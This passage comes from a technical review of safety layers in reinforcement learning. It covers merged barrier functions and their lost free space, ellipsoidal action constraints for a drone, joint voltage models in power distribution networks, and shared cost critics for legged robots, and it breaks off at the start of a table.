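As with the 2018 rule, the result depends on the signals' units, in this case because the units affect the weights. Molnar and Ames suggest rescaling the barriers first, for example with a function that compresses each one into the range from −1 to 1.

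Merging also allows requirements that a list of simultaneous constraints cannot express. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot has to be to the left of, to the right of, above or below the rectangle, but it cannot be all four at once. Molnar and Ames use a smooth maximum for "or" and a smooth minimum for "and". In one simulation they merged 12 barriers for three rectangles into one function with κ = 10, and the robot reached its target without a collision.

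### Passable gaps that count as closed

Wang and colleagues chose κ = 2. The table gives the bound ln(I)/κ for that value and for κ = 10.

| Constraints | Bound at κ = 2 | Bound at κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 1.70 | 0.34 |

The merged barrier reaches these bounds only where all the margins are equal. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) shows that the loss is at least ln(k)/κ where k constraints tie for the minimum, and that constraints with much larger margins add almost nothing to it. In a field of 30 obstacles, the typical loss is therefore well below 1.70. It is largest where several obstacles are equally close, such as in the middle of a narrow gap.

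For each obstacle, Wang and colleagues use a barrier equal to the squared distance to its centre minus the square of a safe radius. Suppose two obstacles each have a safe radius of 1, and their safety circles are 0.2 apart. Midway between them, the robot is 1.1 from both centres, so each barrier equals 1.21 − 1 = 0.21 and both constraints hold. With κ = 2, however, the merged barrier is 0.21 − 0.35 = −0.14, so the gap counts as closed. The same happens to any gap between these obstacles narrower than about 0.32. In the corridor example, the merged barrier with κ = 2 permits only positions from about 0.26 to 0.74 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, while κ = 10 restores almost the whole range.

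Coker and Cui tested this effect with a simulated vehicle that had to pass between two obstacles. Their planner simulates many random action sequences, passes each action through the filter, and favours the sequences with the lowest cost. They predicted that the gap would close when κ times the true margin in its middle was below ln 2, about 0.69. None of the 1,050 runs below that threshold got through. The vehicle got through in 86% of the 350 runs between 0.69 and 1, and in all 3,000 runs above 1. Simulating more sequences cannot help below the threshold, because the filter keeps them all out of the gap. No run broke a constraint, but below the threshold the vehicle almost always got stuck.

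A larger κ reduces the loss but makes the slope of h change more abruptly. Arslan and Atanasov illustrate this with a robot among obstacle points. At κ = 2, the merged barrier misclassified whether the robot's own position was safe. At κ = 10, the classification was correct but the distance was still inaccurate. At κ = 100, the distance was accurate but the slope was less smooth. Very large values can also cause numerical errors. On a map with nine constraints, Coker and Cui recorded no violations at κ = 5, 20 or 50, but 34 at 200 and 53 at 1,000. These values do not carry over to other tasks, because multiplying every barrier by 10 has the same effect as multiplying κ by 10.

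Coker and Cui prefer to keep the exact minimum and enforce every barrier whose value is within a small tolerance of it. On the nine-constraint map, this caused no violations. Enforcing only the smallest barrier caused violations and made the actions switch back and forth more. The exact minimum is therefore good for finding which constraints matter but works poorly as the only constraint. Enforcing all the barriers within the tolerance again requires a quadratic program, and the designer has to ensure that it has a solution. Coker and Cui note that their tests do not show how often smoothing closes a useful route in other environments.

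*Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (Wei, Li and Zhang, 2026) reduces a related loss of permitted space. They cover the path ahead of a robot with overlapping safe regions, and the robot must be in at least one. The smooth maximum that combines the regions can overestimate the true maximum, so the usual remedy subtracts ln(N)/κ everywhere, where N is the number of regions. Their method subtracts less where one region clearly dominates, and the permitted space still lies inside the regions. But they also combine each region's walls with a smooth minimum, and the adjustment does not recover the space lost in that step.

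### Three obstacles and 200 test trials

Wang and colleagues trained a policy to reach a target area past three obstacles. They used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards randomness in the policy so it keeps exploring. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. The smallest of the three barriers stayed positive throughout, so the robot never entered an obstacle's safe radius, even while the policy was poor. After training, the robot stayed safe in all 200 test trials.

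They then compared the time per training step with that of two general solvers for the unmerged quadratic program. One solves many programs in a batch, and the other, CVXPYLayer, handles a wider class of optimisation problems. Both compute the gradients that training needs.

| Constraints | Closed form | Batch solver | CVXPYLayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 s | 0.13 s | 0.84 s |
| 10 | 0.024 s | 0.25 s | 1.45 s |
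| 30 | 0.043 s | 0.40 s | 2.26 s |

The closed form is 7 to 10 times as fast as the batch solver. Going from 3 to 30 constraints multiplies its computing time by 2.4 and the batch solver's by 3.1, but the speedup does not grow steadily with the number of constraints. Wang and colleagues report only computing times for 10 and 30 constraints, so the safety results cover only three obstacles. They also do not measure how much room the robot lost to smoothing.

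These experiments do not test a learned safety model. Wang and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known, and they write each barrier by hand from the obstacle's position. The network learns only the policy. If the sensitivities were unknown, the merged formula would still need one for every constraint, because it averages them. Merging in this way saves solving time but does not reduce the modelling. Training a network to predict the merged signal directly would reduce it, but this approach failed in the corridor.

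One network can serve many constraints if they are all of the same kind. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a learned barrier for a robot and a single obstacle. The filter evaluates the same network once for each obstacle and merges the results with log-sum-exp. Obstacles are similar enough for this to work, unlike a temperature and a pressure. However, the robot may be able to avoid each obstacle separately but not all of them together, and then even the exact minimum of the pairwise barriers can overstate how safe the robot is.

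### When the merged function is a valid barrier

The safety guarantee of Wang and colleagues assumes that the merged function is a valid barrier function, meaning that every relevant state has an action that satisfies the merged inequality. Molnar and Ames say that their construction does not ensure this. It can fail where the weighted sensitivities cancel, because the action then has no immediate effect on h, and the inequality holds only if h is not already falling too fast on its own.

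A cooling plant can reach such a state. Suppose each unit of pump speed raises the temperature margin by 1 per minute and lowers the pressure margin by 2 per minute, while outside heat lowers the temperature margin by 1.5 per minute. The temperature margin is 1, the pressure margin is 1.35, and κ is 2. No margin may shrink by more than its current value per minute. The temperature constraint then requires a pump speed of at least 0.5, and the pressure constraint allows at most 0.67, so a speed of 0.6 satisfies both.

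The merged barrier gives temperature a weight of ⅔ and pressure a weight of ⅓. The combined sensitivity is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0. The merged margin is 0.80, and the outside heat lowers it by ⅔ × 1.5 = 1 per minute whatever the pump does. This is faster than the permitted 0.80 per minute, so no action satisfies the merged inequality. The closed-form layer then passes any proposed action through unchanged, even a bad one.

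The mismatch arises because the smooth minimum is smaller than either margin, which makes the merged inequality stricter. The mismatch shrinks as κ grows. For "or" requirements, the smooth maximum is larger than every separate barrier. Molnar and Ames prove that this smooth maximum is valid whenever the separate inequalities are compatible, but they have no matching result for "and" requirements.

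*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), which also relies on a merged barrier, states that the barrier is not automatically valid when actuator limits bound the action. It adds that a continuous-time guarantee does not carry over exactly to a controller that holds each action until the next update. Wang and colleagues leave explicit action limits to future work.

Alan and De Schutter (2025), in *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give a condition under which the merged function is valid. The safe region must be bounded, and there must be a controller that respects the actuator limits and strictly raises every barrier that has reached zero. The merged function of N barriers is then valid if

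κ > max{ ln(N)/ε, (1/d) ln( N(r + M)/r ) }.

The number ε is the width of a band just inside the edge of the safe region. Within that band, the controller raises the smallest barrier at a rate of at least r, no barrier changes faster than M, and every other barrier is larger than the smallest by at least d. The weights of the other barriers shrink like exp(−κd), so once κ is large enough, those barriers can fall at rate M without outweighing the rise of the smallest.

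The proof needs repair because the difference between two barriers shrinks to zero where they cross, so no positive d fits the whole band. The argument still works if d instead separates the barriers that the controller is certain to raise from those that may fall, because the controller raises both barriers near a crossing at the edge. A suitable κ therefore exists, but the formula gives a reliable value only with this second definition of d.

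Their example is an object with inertia and a limited force. It has 21 barriers, most of which check the same limit at successive moments of a predicted emergency manoeuvre. Alan and De Schutter measured d as about 0.005 on a grid of states and obtained a threshold of about 1,451. A finer grid could find a smaller d and hence a higher threshold. They simulated five runs that differed in how fast the margin could shrink. The merged inequality with κ = 1,524 always had a solution, while the 21 separate inequalities at times had no common solution in four of the runs. Merging can make a filter more reliable if κ suits the system, but a suitable κ may be hundreds of times larger than the value of 2 that worked in the obstacle field.

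### One ellipse instead of many walls

A merged constraint does not have to be linear in the action. In the corridor, the two requirements together are equivalent to

(x + a − 0.5)² ≤ 0.16.

This single inequality has no kink, and it keeps the displacement from 0.45 no larger than 0.45, just as the two separate models do. With more action components, the corresponding shape is an ellipse or an ellipsoid.

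*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) uses such a constraint for a simulated drone in a maze. A planner with a map covers the route with overlapping cells, each an ellipsoid in the combined space of positions and velocities. The drone's next state depends linearly on its acceleration, so the accelerations that keep it in the current cell form an ellipse. One inequality thus replaces a separate constraint for each nearby wall.

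Finding the nearest point of an ellipse generally takes an iterative calculation, and stopping early can leave the answer outside. The layer avoids this by starting at the centre v of the ellipse and moving outwards. Write the ellipse as q(u) ≤ 1, where q(u) = (u − v)ᵀM(u − v) and the matrix M sets its shape. Each step replaces the current point u with

u − γ[ u − a₀ + 2m q(u)^(k−1) M(u − v) ].

The term u − a₀ pulls the point towards the proposed action a₀, and the last term pulls it back towards the centre. As k increases with each step, this second pull weakens inside the ellipse but stays strong at the edge. Findeisen and colleagues prove that every step ends inside the ellipse if the penalty weight m is large enough and the step size γ is small enough. They also bound the distance to the exact answer. For a circle of radius 1 around zero and a proposal of (2, 0), their rule gives m =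 ½ and γ = ½ with k = 1, and the first step lands exactly on the nearest point, (1, 0).

The policy used distance readings from a laser scanner and learned to imitate a slower controller that knew the map. With a ten-step layer, the drone never touched a wall in the narrow test mazes, even before the policy had learned anything, although it also reached no goals before training. Without the layer, the drone hit a wall on every flight with the untrained policy. Calculating a command took 22 microseconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 0.8 milliseconds for the controller it imitated.

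The team also compared policies trained with the layer to policies that received it only after training. With 10,000 training examples, the first group reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights and the second in 60. With 20,000 examples, the counts were 90 and 102, and with the full data set of about 83,000, they were 96 and 102. Each figure combines only three training runs, so these results do not show a consistent benefit from training with the layer.

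An ellipse excludes some safe actions. Even with the full data set, the layer changed about two fifths of the proposed actions, and Findeisen and colleagues point out that a correction does not necessarily mean a collision was near. The share of safe actions excluded tends to grow with the number of action components. The largest ellipse inside a rectangle covers 79% of its area, and the largest ellipsoid inside a three-dimensional box fills 52% of its volume. With 12 components, as in the cooling plants of Luo and colleagues, the largest ellipsoid fills only 0.03% of the box.

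As in the obstacle field of Wang and colleagues, the safety model comes from known equations, not data. The guarantee covers the drone's predicted motion but not gusts of wind, which pushed some simulated flights out of their cells. The layer handles only one ellipse at a time, so the planner must pick one cell where two overlap. Findeisen and colleagues plan to extend the method to regions made of several overlapping ellipsoids.

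## One model for every voltage in a power network

A joint model keeps every constraint separate, unlike a merged signal, and reduces only the modelling work. Researchers have tried this on distribution networks, which carry electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. One model predicts the voltage at every connection point, and a quadratic program enforces all the voltage limits together.

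### Why one device moves many voltages

Engineers call a connection point a bus and give its voltage in per unit (p.u.), where 1 is the nominal value. Each bus has its own voltage limits because equipment there can fail if the voltage is too high or too low. Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, give the usual range as 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. Rooftop solar panels can raise voltages above this range at midday, and heavy loads can drop them below it at night.

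The inverters that connect solar panels to the network can help control its voltages. Besides supplying active power, which delivers energy, an inverter can inject or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

Most distribution networks branch like a tree, with a single path from the substation to each bus. The voltage changes along each line roughly in proportion to the power flowing through it. When an inverter at the far end of a path injects reactive power, less has to come from the substation, so the flow changes along the whole path. This changes the voltage at every bus on the path and its side branches.

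### A linear model of 33 voltages

*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) considers building owners who earn money by using less electricity or discharging batteries when the wider grid needs power. The owners want to control their own equipment but lack the operator's data on the network's layout and lines, so they need a voltage model that works without these data.

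The test network has 33 buses and 32 lines, with buildings at five of the buses. Each building has its own policy, which uses only local information to propose how much to reduce demand and how fast to charge or discharge the battery, so the joint action has ten components. A single regressor then uses the observations and actions of all five buildings to predict the voltages at all 33 buses, including the 28 without a building. Finally, a projection corrects the joint action by solving the usual quadratic program, with an upper and a lower limit on each predicted voltage.

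Mylonas and colleagues chose a regressor that is linear in the actions so that the solver would find the best solution. It is an ordinary linear regression, so each sensitivity is the same in every state. Although the policies act separately, the projection needs all five proposed actions in one place.

The regressor does not use the layout as an input, but its training data came from power-flow calculations that require it. A real group of owners would need measured voltages from every bus instead, and Mylonas and colleagues leave incomplete measurements to future work. In cross-validation on the simulated data, the model explained 99.3% of the variance in the voltages, and its mean absolute error was about 0.00138 p.u., roughly a seventieth of the width of the usual band. The simulations varied the power flows widely, which should help the regressor learn the effects of actions, but neither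 figure measures the sensitivities separately.

The team trained the policies for 1,000 episodes with two years of historical data and tested them on one week. They compared the filtered policies with two standard multi-agent methods, MADDPG and MAPPO, that discouraged voltage violations only through a penalty. They also used MADDPG to train the filtered policies. The optimum in the table comes from a calculation with perfect knowledge of the network and of future prices and demand.

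| Method | Shortfall in net benefit from the optimum | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG with safety layer | 12% | 0 |
| MADDPG with penalty | 15% | 1 |
| MAPPO with penalty | 16% | 3 |

The safety layer also kept the violation cost at zero throughout training. However, violations were rare even without it, so one week of testing gives little evidence of how well it prevents them. The penalty was also weak, at €1 per p.u. of violation. Exceeding a limit by 0.01 p.u. cost only a cent or two, while breaking the battery or demand-reduction rules cost €10 per kilowatt-hour.

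Mylonas and colleagues attribute the zero violations to the design, but the projection guarantees only that the predicted voltages stay within the band. It leaves no margin for error, so when a constraint is active, even a slight misprediction can put the real voltage outside the band. During training, their algorithm also added random noise to the actions after the projection. This caused no violations, which suggests that the voltages were usually not close to the limits.

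### Shared lines, shared parameters

Mylonas and colleagues argue that predicting all the buses together captures the dependencies between them and improves accuracy. An ordinary linear regression cannot gain accuracy this way, because it has no hidden layer and least squares fits the weights of each output independently. Fitting 33 separate regressions to the same data would give the same predictions. The experiment therefore shows that one linear model can supply a filter with 33 signals, but not that shared features help.

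The physics of the network gives a better reason to expect that they would. If losses in the lines are small and the voltages are close to 1 p.u., then

v = v₀ + Rp + Xq.

Here v is the list of bus voltages, v₀ is the substation voltage, and p and q list the active and reactive power injected at each bus. When the action is q, row i of the matrix X holds the sensitivities of voltage i to that action, and row i of the matrix R holds its sensitivities to active power.

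On an unbranched feeder, a single line of n segments with a bus at the end of each, let xₖ be the reactance of segment k. Reactance is the electrical property that determines how strongly reactive power changes the voltage along a segment. Reactive power injected at bus j changes the flow on segments 1 to j. The voltage at bus i is the substation voltage plus the changes along segments 1 to i. Only the segments on both paths contribute to the sensitivity, so

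Xᵢⱼ = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ, where m is the smaller of i and j.

All n² sensitivities therefore follow from n numbers. With two buses and equal segments of reactance x,

X = x · [[1, 1], [1, 2]].

A unit injected at bus 1 raises both voltages equally. A unit injected at bus 2 raises the voltage at bus 1 by the same amount and the voltage at bus 2 by twice as much, because it changes the flow on both segments. Measurements at bus 2 therefore also provide information about the first segment, which determines the voltage at bus 1. A neural network with shared hidden layers could represent the voltage change along each segment once and add up these changes for each bus. Predicting both voltages would then be less likely to require separate hidden features than predicting a temperature and a pressure.

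Xu, Domínguez-García and Sauer (2017) used this structure directly in *A Data-driven Voltage Control Framework for Power Distribution Systems*. They assumed the controller is given the tree layout and each line's ratio of resistance to reactance, so they estimated only the reactances and calculated R and X from them. In a simulated network with 37 buses and 36 lines, one set of measurements is enough in theory. An ordinary regression on the active and reactive power at 36 buses has 72 inputs, so it needs at least 72 sets.

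With 20 noisy sets of measurements, the average error in the reactances was about 6% of their mean value, but the average error in the entries of X was 2.4% of theirs. These sensitivities are probably more accurate because they are sums of line values, in which some errors cancel. A filter needs accurate sensitivities, so it can tolerate larger errors in the individual line values.

### Several voltages at their limits

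Nearby buses share most of their path to the substation, so their voltages often leave the band together. Suppose that each segment in the two-bus case adds 0.002 p.u. per unit of reactive power, and that the proposed action would give voltages of 1.060 and 1.066. The smallest correction that brings both down to 1.05 reduces the injection by 2 units at bus 1 and 3 units at bus 2. The voltage at bus 1 then falls by 0.002 × (2 + 3) = 0.010 and the voltage at bus 2 by 0.002 × (2 + 2 × 3) = 0.016, so both constraints are active.

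Correcting for bus 1 alone would leave bus 2 at 1.051, and correcting for bus 2 alone would leave bus 1 at 1.0504. These misses are small because the two voltages respond similarly. They can be much larger if one bus is above the band while another is below it, because an action that lowers the first voltage usually lowers the second too.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (*SAVER*, 2021) rejected the 2018 closed-form correction because more than one voltage limit is usually active, and used a standard solver for the full quadratic program instead. They took R and X from known network parameters rather than learning them, so reinforcement learning trained only the policy. They suggested that operators without these parameters could estimate them from past data, but left to future work how much to tighten the limits to allow for estimation errors.

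The filter was tested on a 13-bus network, with solar and load data from real systems and a new action every six seconds. The resulting voltages came from the full power-flow equations, so the test included the linear model's errors.

| Controller | Voltages outside the limits | Average reactive power (kVAr) | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 9.96% | 1.968 | 9.0 ms |
| Learned policy | 10.82% | 1.543 | 8.9 ms |
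| Learned policy with filter | 0.01% | 1.829 | 19.2 ms |

On the day that Chen and colleagues plotted, the learned policy without the filter left more than half the buses above the upper voltage limit at noon. The filter lowered several voltages at once, but this took about 19% more reactive power. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining violations (0.01%) either to errors in the linear model or to states in which the inverters could not bring every voltage within its limits.

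This is much stronger evidence for the filter than the single week in the study by Mylonas and colleagues, because the unfiltered policy often broke the limits. But it applies to a model that engineers wrote down, in a network whose parameters they knew.

### One network with shared hidden layers

Shi, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control*, trained a fully joint model. Their neural network combines the observations and actions of all the solar inverters, passes them through shared hidden layers, and outputs one voltage for each bus from a final layer. They trained it on data from random actions, minimising the squared error averaged over all the buses. They gave it no information about the grid's layout and did not adapt its architecture to a particular grid.

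At each step, the neural network predicts the voltages that the proposed actions would cause. If any voltage would break a limit, backpropagation computes how sensitive each voltage is to each action. A quadratic program then uses these sensitivities to find the smallest change to the actions that keeps every predicted voltage within its limits, which are tightened slightly to allow for errors.

Unlike the 2018 model, this network can represent nonlinear effects. The filter treats it as linear only near the proposed action, an approximation that works for small corrections. Shi and colleagues expected corrections to be small because voltages in their simulations drifted slowly past the limits instead of jumping far beyond them.

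The three networks used to test the filter had 33, 141 and 322 buses, with 6, 22 and 38 inverters respectively. For the largest, the 2018 design would have needed more than 300 separate sensitivity networks. The main measure was the control rate, the share of time steps in which every voltage was within its limits. With the filter, the control rate on the smallest network was about 95% in almost every month. On the largest, it was about 80% from May to August, when strong sunlight made the task hardest and the unfiltered policies did very poorly. The filtered policy had the highest control rate in every month on all three networks.

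A control rate of 80% means that at least one voltage was outside its limits in a fifth of the steps. The measure becomes stricter as networks grow, because a single bus outside its limits makes the whole step count as a failure. The larger network had only 38 inverters for more than 300 voltages, so in some states there may have been no inverter settings that kept every voltage within its limits. The control rate does not distinguish such states from errors in the model. Su and colleagues consider safety layers well suited to voltage control, where the state clearly indicates how to adjust an action, but they warn that a linear approximation may not guarantee strict compliance.

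The comparison between filtered and unfiltered policies shows that a joint model can support a useful filter for hundreds of signals of the same kind. It does not show whether the joint network predicted voltages better than separate networks would have.

The filter needs measurements from the whole network at every step, so Shi and colleagues also trained policies to reproduce its corrections from local measurements alone. These policies could do better than the filter on the two smaller networks. On the largest, they improved on the original policy but did not match the filter.

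Merging the voltages into one cost would discard information that the filter uses. Qu and colleagues, who trained policies with such a cost, point out that a 0-or-1 version gives the learner too little information in a large network, because the cost is the same whether one bus is outside its limits or a hundred are. They also tried a graded version that halves the cost if at least 90% of the buses are within their limits, but this still does not identify the buses that are outside them.

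### When lines or loads change

Operators sometimes open one switch and close another, which changes the path from the substation to a bus. Suppose the two-bus feeder now receives its power from the other end. Bus 2 is then closer to the substation, and the matrix becomes proportional to [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. If the proposed action again leads to voltages of 1.060 and 1.066, a filter that still uses the old matrix makes the same correction of 2 and 3 units. Bus 1 falls to 1.046, which is lower than necessary, but bus 2 falls only to 1.056 and stays above its limit.

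Because the sensitivities share the same physics, one change can make many of them wrong at once. On an unbranched feeder, a change in the first segment's reactance affects every entry of X, but re-estimating that one number corrects them all. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing one line's parameters during a simulation. A controller that kept the old parameters, which had been exact before the change, let the voltages drop and never brought them back within their limits. A controller that re-estimated the parameters brought the voltages back within limits after 20 time steps. Its estimator used the latest 20 sets of measurements, so by then it had replaced all the data from before the change.

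Changes in load and generation also matter, because the true relationship between power and voltage is not linear. *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control* (Dong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers with a fixed linear model can choose actions that break the real limits, especially when local generation is high compared with demand. Its method re-estimates the sensitivities at each step from recent changes in reactive power and voltage, giving older changes less weight. It also limits how much the action can change at each step, because the estimate is reliable only near the current operating point.

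This method does not need the network's tree layout, but it needs more data than a method that uses that layout. It needs at least as many independent recent changes as there are controllable devices, so a network with 38 inverters needs at least 38. In simulations, the method adapted quickly to changes in load and generation, but the convergence proof of Dong and colleagues assumes that load and generation stay fixed while the method runs.

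*Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (2023) covers voltage control when the network's layout is uncertain. The controller keeps a set of possible network models, removes any that are inconsistent with new measurements, and chooses actions that allow for the remaining uncertainty. The method provably brings the voltages within their limits in finite time. It can also use partial knowledge of the layout.

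Other researchers use graph neural networks, which pass information between connected buses. In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026), graph-based controllers caused fewer voltage violations than a plain neural network in every altered layout of a 69-bus power network. The plain neural network could still run after each change because the list of buses stayed the same, but it received no information about the new connections.

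Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *KAN-Enhanced Graph Learning for Active Voltage Control in Dynamic Power Systems*, changed the power network's layout during the simulation, every 50 steps on a 33-bus network and every 30 steps on a 141-bus network. Each change removed one non-critical line and added another. The critic, the neural network that evaluates actions during training, received the current layout as an input, while the policies used only local measurements.

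| Method | 33 buses, fixed | 33 buses, changing | 141 buses, fixed | 141 buses, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with layout | 98.7% | 98.8% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| MADDPG, no layout | 85.8% | 86.2% | 82.6% | 81.6% |

The percentages are control rates. The policies of Sun and colleagues did best in all four settings, but the changes in layout hardly affected MADDPG either, so they were probably mild. The results are also for policies without a safety filter, which may be more vulnerable to a change in layout because it uses the sensitivities directly to calculate each correction.

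## Ten cost predictors in one network on a legged robot

Voltages suit a joint model because the same power lines affect many of them, but the limits on a walking robot have less in common. The robot may have to keep its joints within their range, its feet from slipping and its body off the ground. These limits differ in units, size and how often the robot violates them. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers under 11 constraints. For ten constraints, they compared one shared network with ten separate ones.

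The networks in that comparison were cost critics, so each output predicted the future cost of one constraint under the current policy. The comparison is still relevant to joint models in general, because outputs that share hidden layers can interfere with one another during training regardless of what they predict.

### How outputs can harm one another

A shared network has hidden layers that all the outputs use and a final layer, or head, for each output. The usual way to train it is to add up the squared errors of all the outputs. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, train a critic with many heads this way. For K outputs, the loss is

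L = ½ Σₖ E[ (yₖ − Vₖ(s))² ],

where Vₖ(s) is the prediction for output k in state s, yₖ is the value it should have predicted, and E is the average over the training data. Training changes each shared weight w in proportion to

Σₖ E[ (yₖ − Vₖ(s)) ∂Vₖ/∂w ].

Every output adds a term to this sum, and outputs with large errors in absolute terms usually add the largest.

Suppose one signal varies by 10 and another by 0.1, and the network predicts each with an error of 10%. The errors are 1 and 0.01, so the squared errors are 1 and 0.0001. Removing the second error would reduce the total squared error by only 0.0001. Reducing the first error from 10% to 9.9% would reduce it by about 0.02, which is 200 times as much, so the second signal barely affects training.

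Separate networks largely avoid this problem. Multiplying a network's whole loss by a constant does not change which weights are best, and common training methods such as Adam mostly cancel the constant by scaling the step for each weight. In a shared network, Adam can do this for each head but not for the shared layers, because their gradient is already the sum of the two signals' gradients.

A difference in scale does the most harm if the network is too small. Suppose a network must predict two signals from two unrelated measurements, x₁ and x₂, which have equal variance. It has only one hidden feature, a weighted sum of the two measurements. If the signals are x₁ and x₂, the network can predict one perfectly and the other not at all, or explain half the variance of each, and the total loss is the same either way. If the signals are 10x₁ and 0.1x₂, the best feature is x₁ alone, and the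 network learns nothing about the second signal. With two features, it could predict both perfectly at any scale, although the smaller signal might take much longer to learn.

Two outputs can also require opposite changes to a shared weight. If increasing the weight improves the prediction of foot slip but decreasing it improves the prediction of body height, their terms in the gradient partly cancel. Researchers say that two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative. A small gradient step that reduces one output's error then increases the other's.

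Another problem is that rare events give the network few examples to learn from. If a robot's body touches the ground in 0.2% of steps, 10,000 steps of data contain only about 20 contacts. A network that always predicts no contact has a mean squared error of 0.002 for the next step's cost. A critic learns somewhat more from each contact, because the contact also changes the correct prediction for the steps that led up to it, but all these examples come from the same few events.

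*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports how well a learned predictor tracked a continuous cost based on the speed of simulated robots. The predictor stayed at zero through a long cost-free opening phase and responded when costs appeared. The paper did not measure this for the sparse cost in its other test, a combat game where losing a unit is the cost.

### Remedies from multi-task learning

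Multi-task learning trains one network for several purposes. Its simplest remedy for differences in scale is to divide each signal by its typical variation before training. In the example above, both errors become 0.1 and both squared errors become 0.01. Weighting the losses by 1/100 and 100 has the same effect on the total, because it also turns the squared errors of 1 and 0.0001 into 0.01 each. A designer can also give some constraints extra weight, for example those that are dangerous to break.

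Normalising does not add examples of rare events. A 0-or-1 cost that occurs in 0.2% of steps has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so each event has a value of about 22 after normalisation. The few events then strongly affect the shared weights, and the result depends on which events the data happen to contain.

The scale problem occurs in reinforcement learning when tasks share a critic. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) reports that differences in reward size implicitly rank the tasks, and that normalising the rewards only partly removes this effect. It worked better to divide the range of possible values into bins, have the critic predict a probability for each bin, and train it with cross-entropy, a standard loss for probabilities. The gradient for each bin's score is the difference between two probabilities, so its size cannot exceed 1, however large the reward. *Reward-Conditioned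 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains one critic for many versions of a reward, reports much larger gains with larger networks. This fits the idea that outputs sharing a network compete for its capacity.

Separate heads are already standard, but they keep signals separate only in the last layer. Some designers reduce the number of heads by grouping signals. For legged robots, *APEX* (2025) uses two heads by default, one for imitating a reference motion and one for everything else. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) uses three. Each head then predicts the sum of its group's signals, so a large signal can still mask a small one in the same group.

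A more elaborate remedy adjusts the gradients themselves. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a well-known method, PCGrad, which removes the part of one gradient that points against another. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) have a dot product of −0.5. Adding half of the first to the second gives (0, 1), which no longer points against the first. Such methods usually need a separate gradient for every output, which takes extra time and memory.

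Researchers disagree about whether this effort is worthwhile. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found, in tests that included reinforcement learning, that simply adding the losses matched or beat complex methods if the network also had ordinary regularisation, which discourages it from fitting noise. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that the share of conflicting gradients does not correlate well with a network's performance. One possible reason is that at the best compromise between two outputs, their gradients add up to zero, so they either vanish or point in exactly opposite directions. Conflict late in training can therefore mean that the network has already found the best compromise.

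In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) view specialized methods more favorably on hard problems. They compared the plain sum of losses with fixed weights and with methods that adjust losses or gradients during training. The table shows average performance relative to a separate network for each task, and negative numbers mean that sharing a network was worse.

| Problem | Tasks | Plain sum | Fixed weights | Best special method |
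|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping digits | 2 | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | 3 | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Properties of molecules | 11 | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Fixed weights did almost as well as the best special method, but Gama and Grassi took these weights from earlier runs of such methods. Finding them by trial and error is impractical for many tasks. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) searched extensively for good weights on image tasks, and the shared network then came close to separate networks or beat them.

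The molecular problem is the closest of the three to a critic with ten outputs, and it shows that normalising is not always enough. The team had already normalised the 11 properties, yet the plain sum more than doubled the average error compared with separate networks. The increase ranged from 8% to 849% across properties. With the best special method, one property improved by 15%, while another still had almost five times the error of its separate network.

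Gama and Grassi measured interference as the cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the average gradient. It was about 0.7 in the easiest two-task problems, 0.45 for the street scenes with three tasks and 0.3 for the molecules. The special methods helped more where the similarity was lower. However, this measure falls as tasks are added, even if no gradients conflict. For K perpendicular gradients of equal length, it is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. The molecular gradients may therefore be mostly unrelated, not opposed, although unrelated outputs can still compete for the same hidden features.

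### Eleven constraints on seven robots

Kim and colleagues wanted to replace most of the hand-tuned reward terms for training walking robots. Earlier controllers often had ten or more. Theirs used three, which rewarded following the commanded velocity, low torque and smooth motion, and used constraints for everything else.

Six constraints limit how often undesirable events happen: joint angles, speeds and torques outside their ranges, contact with anything except the feet, a body that is too low or too tilted, and feet that touch the ground at the wrong time in the gait. The other five limit averages: body motion in directions nobody commanded, slipping feet, feet that rise too little, feet that rise too much, and differences between left and right. To the team's knowledge, nobody had used so many constraints in constrained reinforcement learning before.

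The team trained policies in simulation for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. The table gives some of the costs after training for Atlas and for Raibo, a four-legged robot.

| Signal | Limit | Raibo | Atlas |
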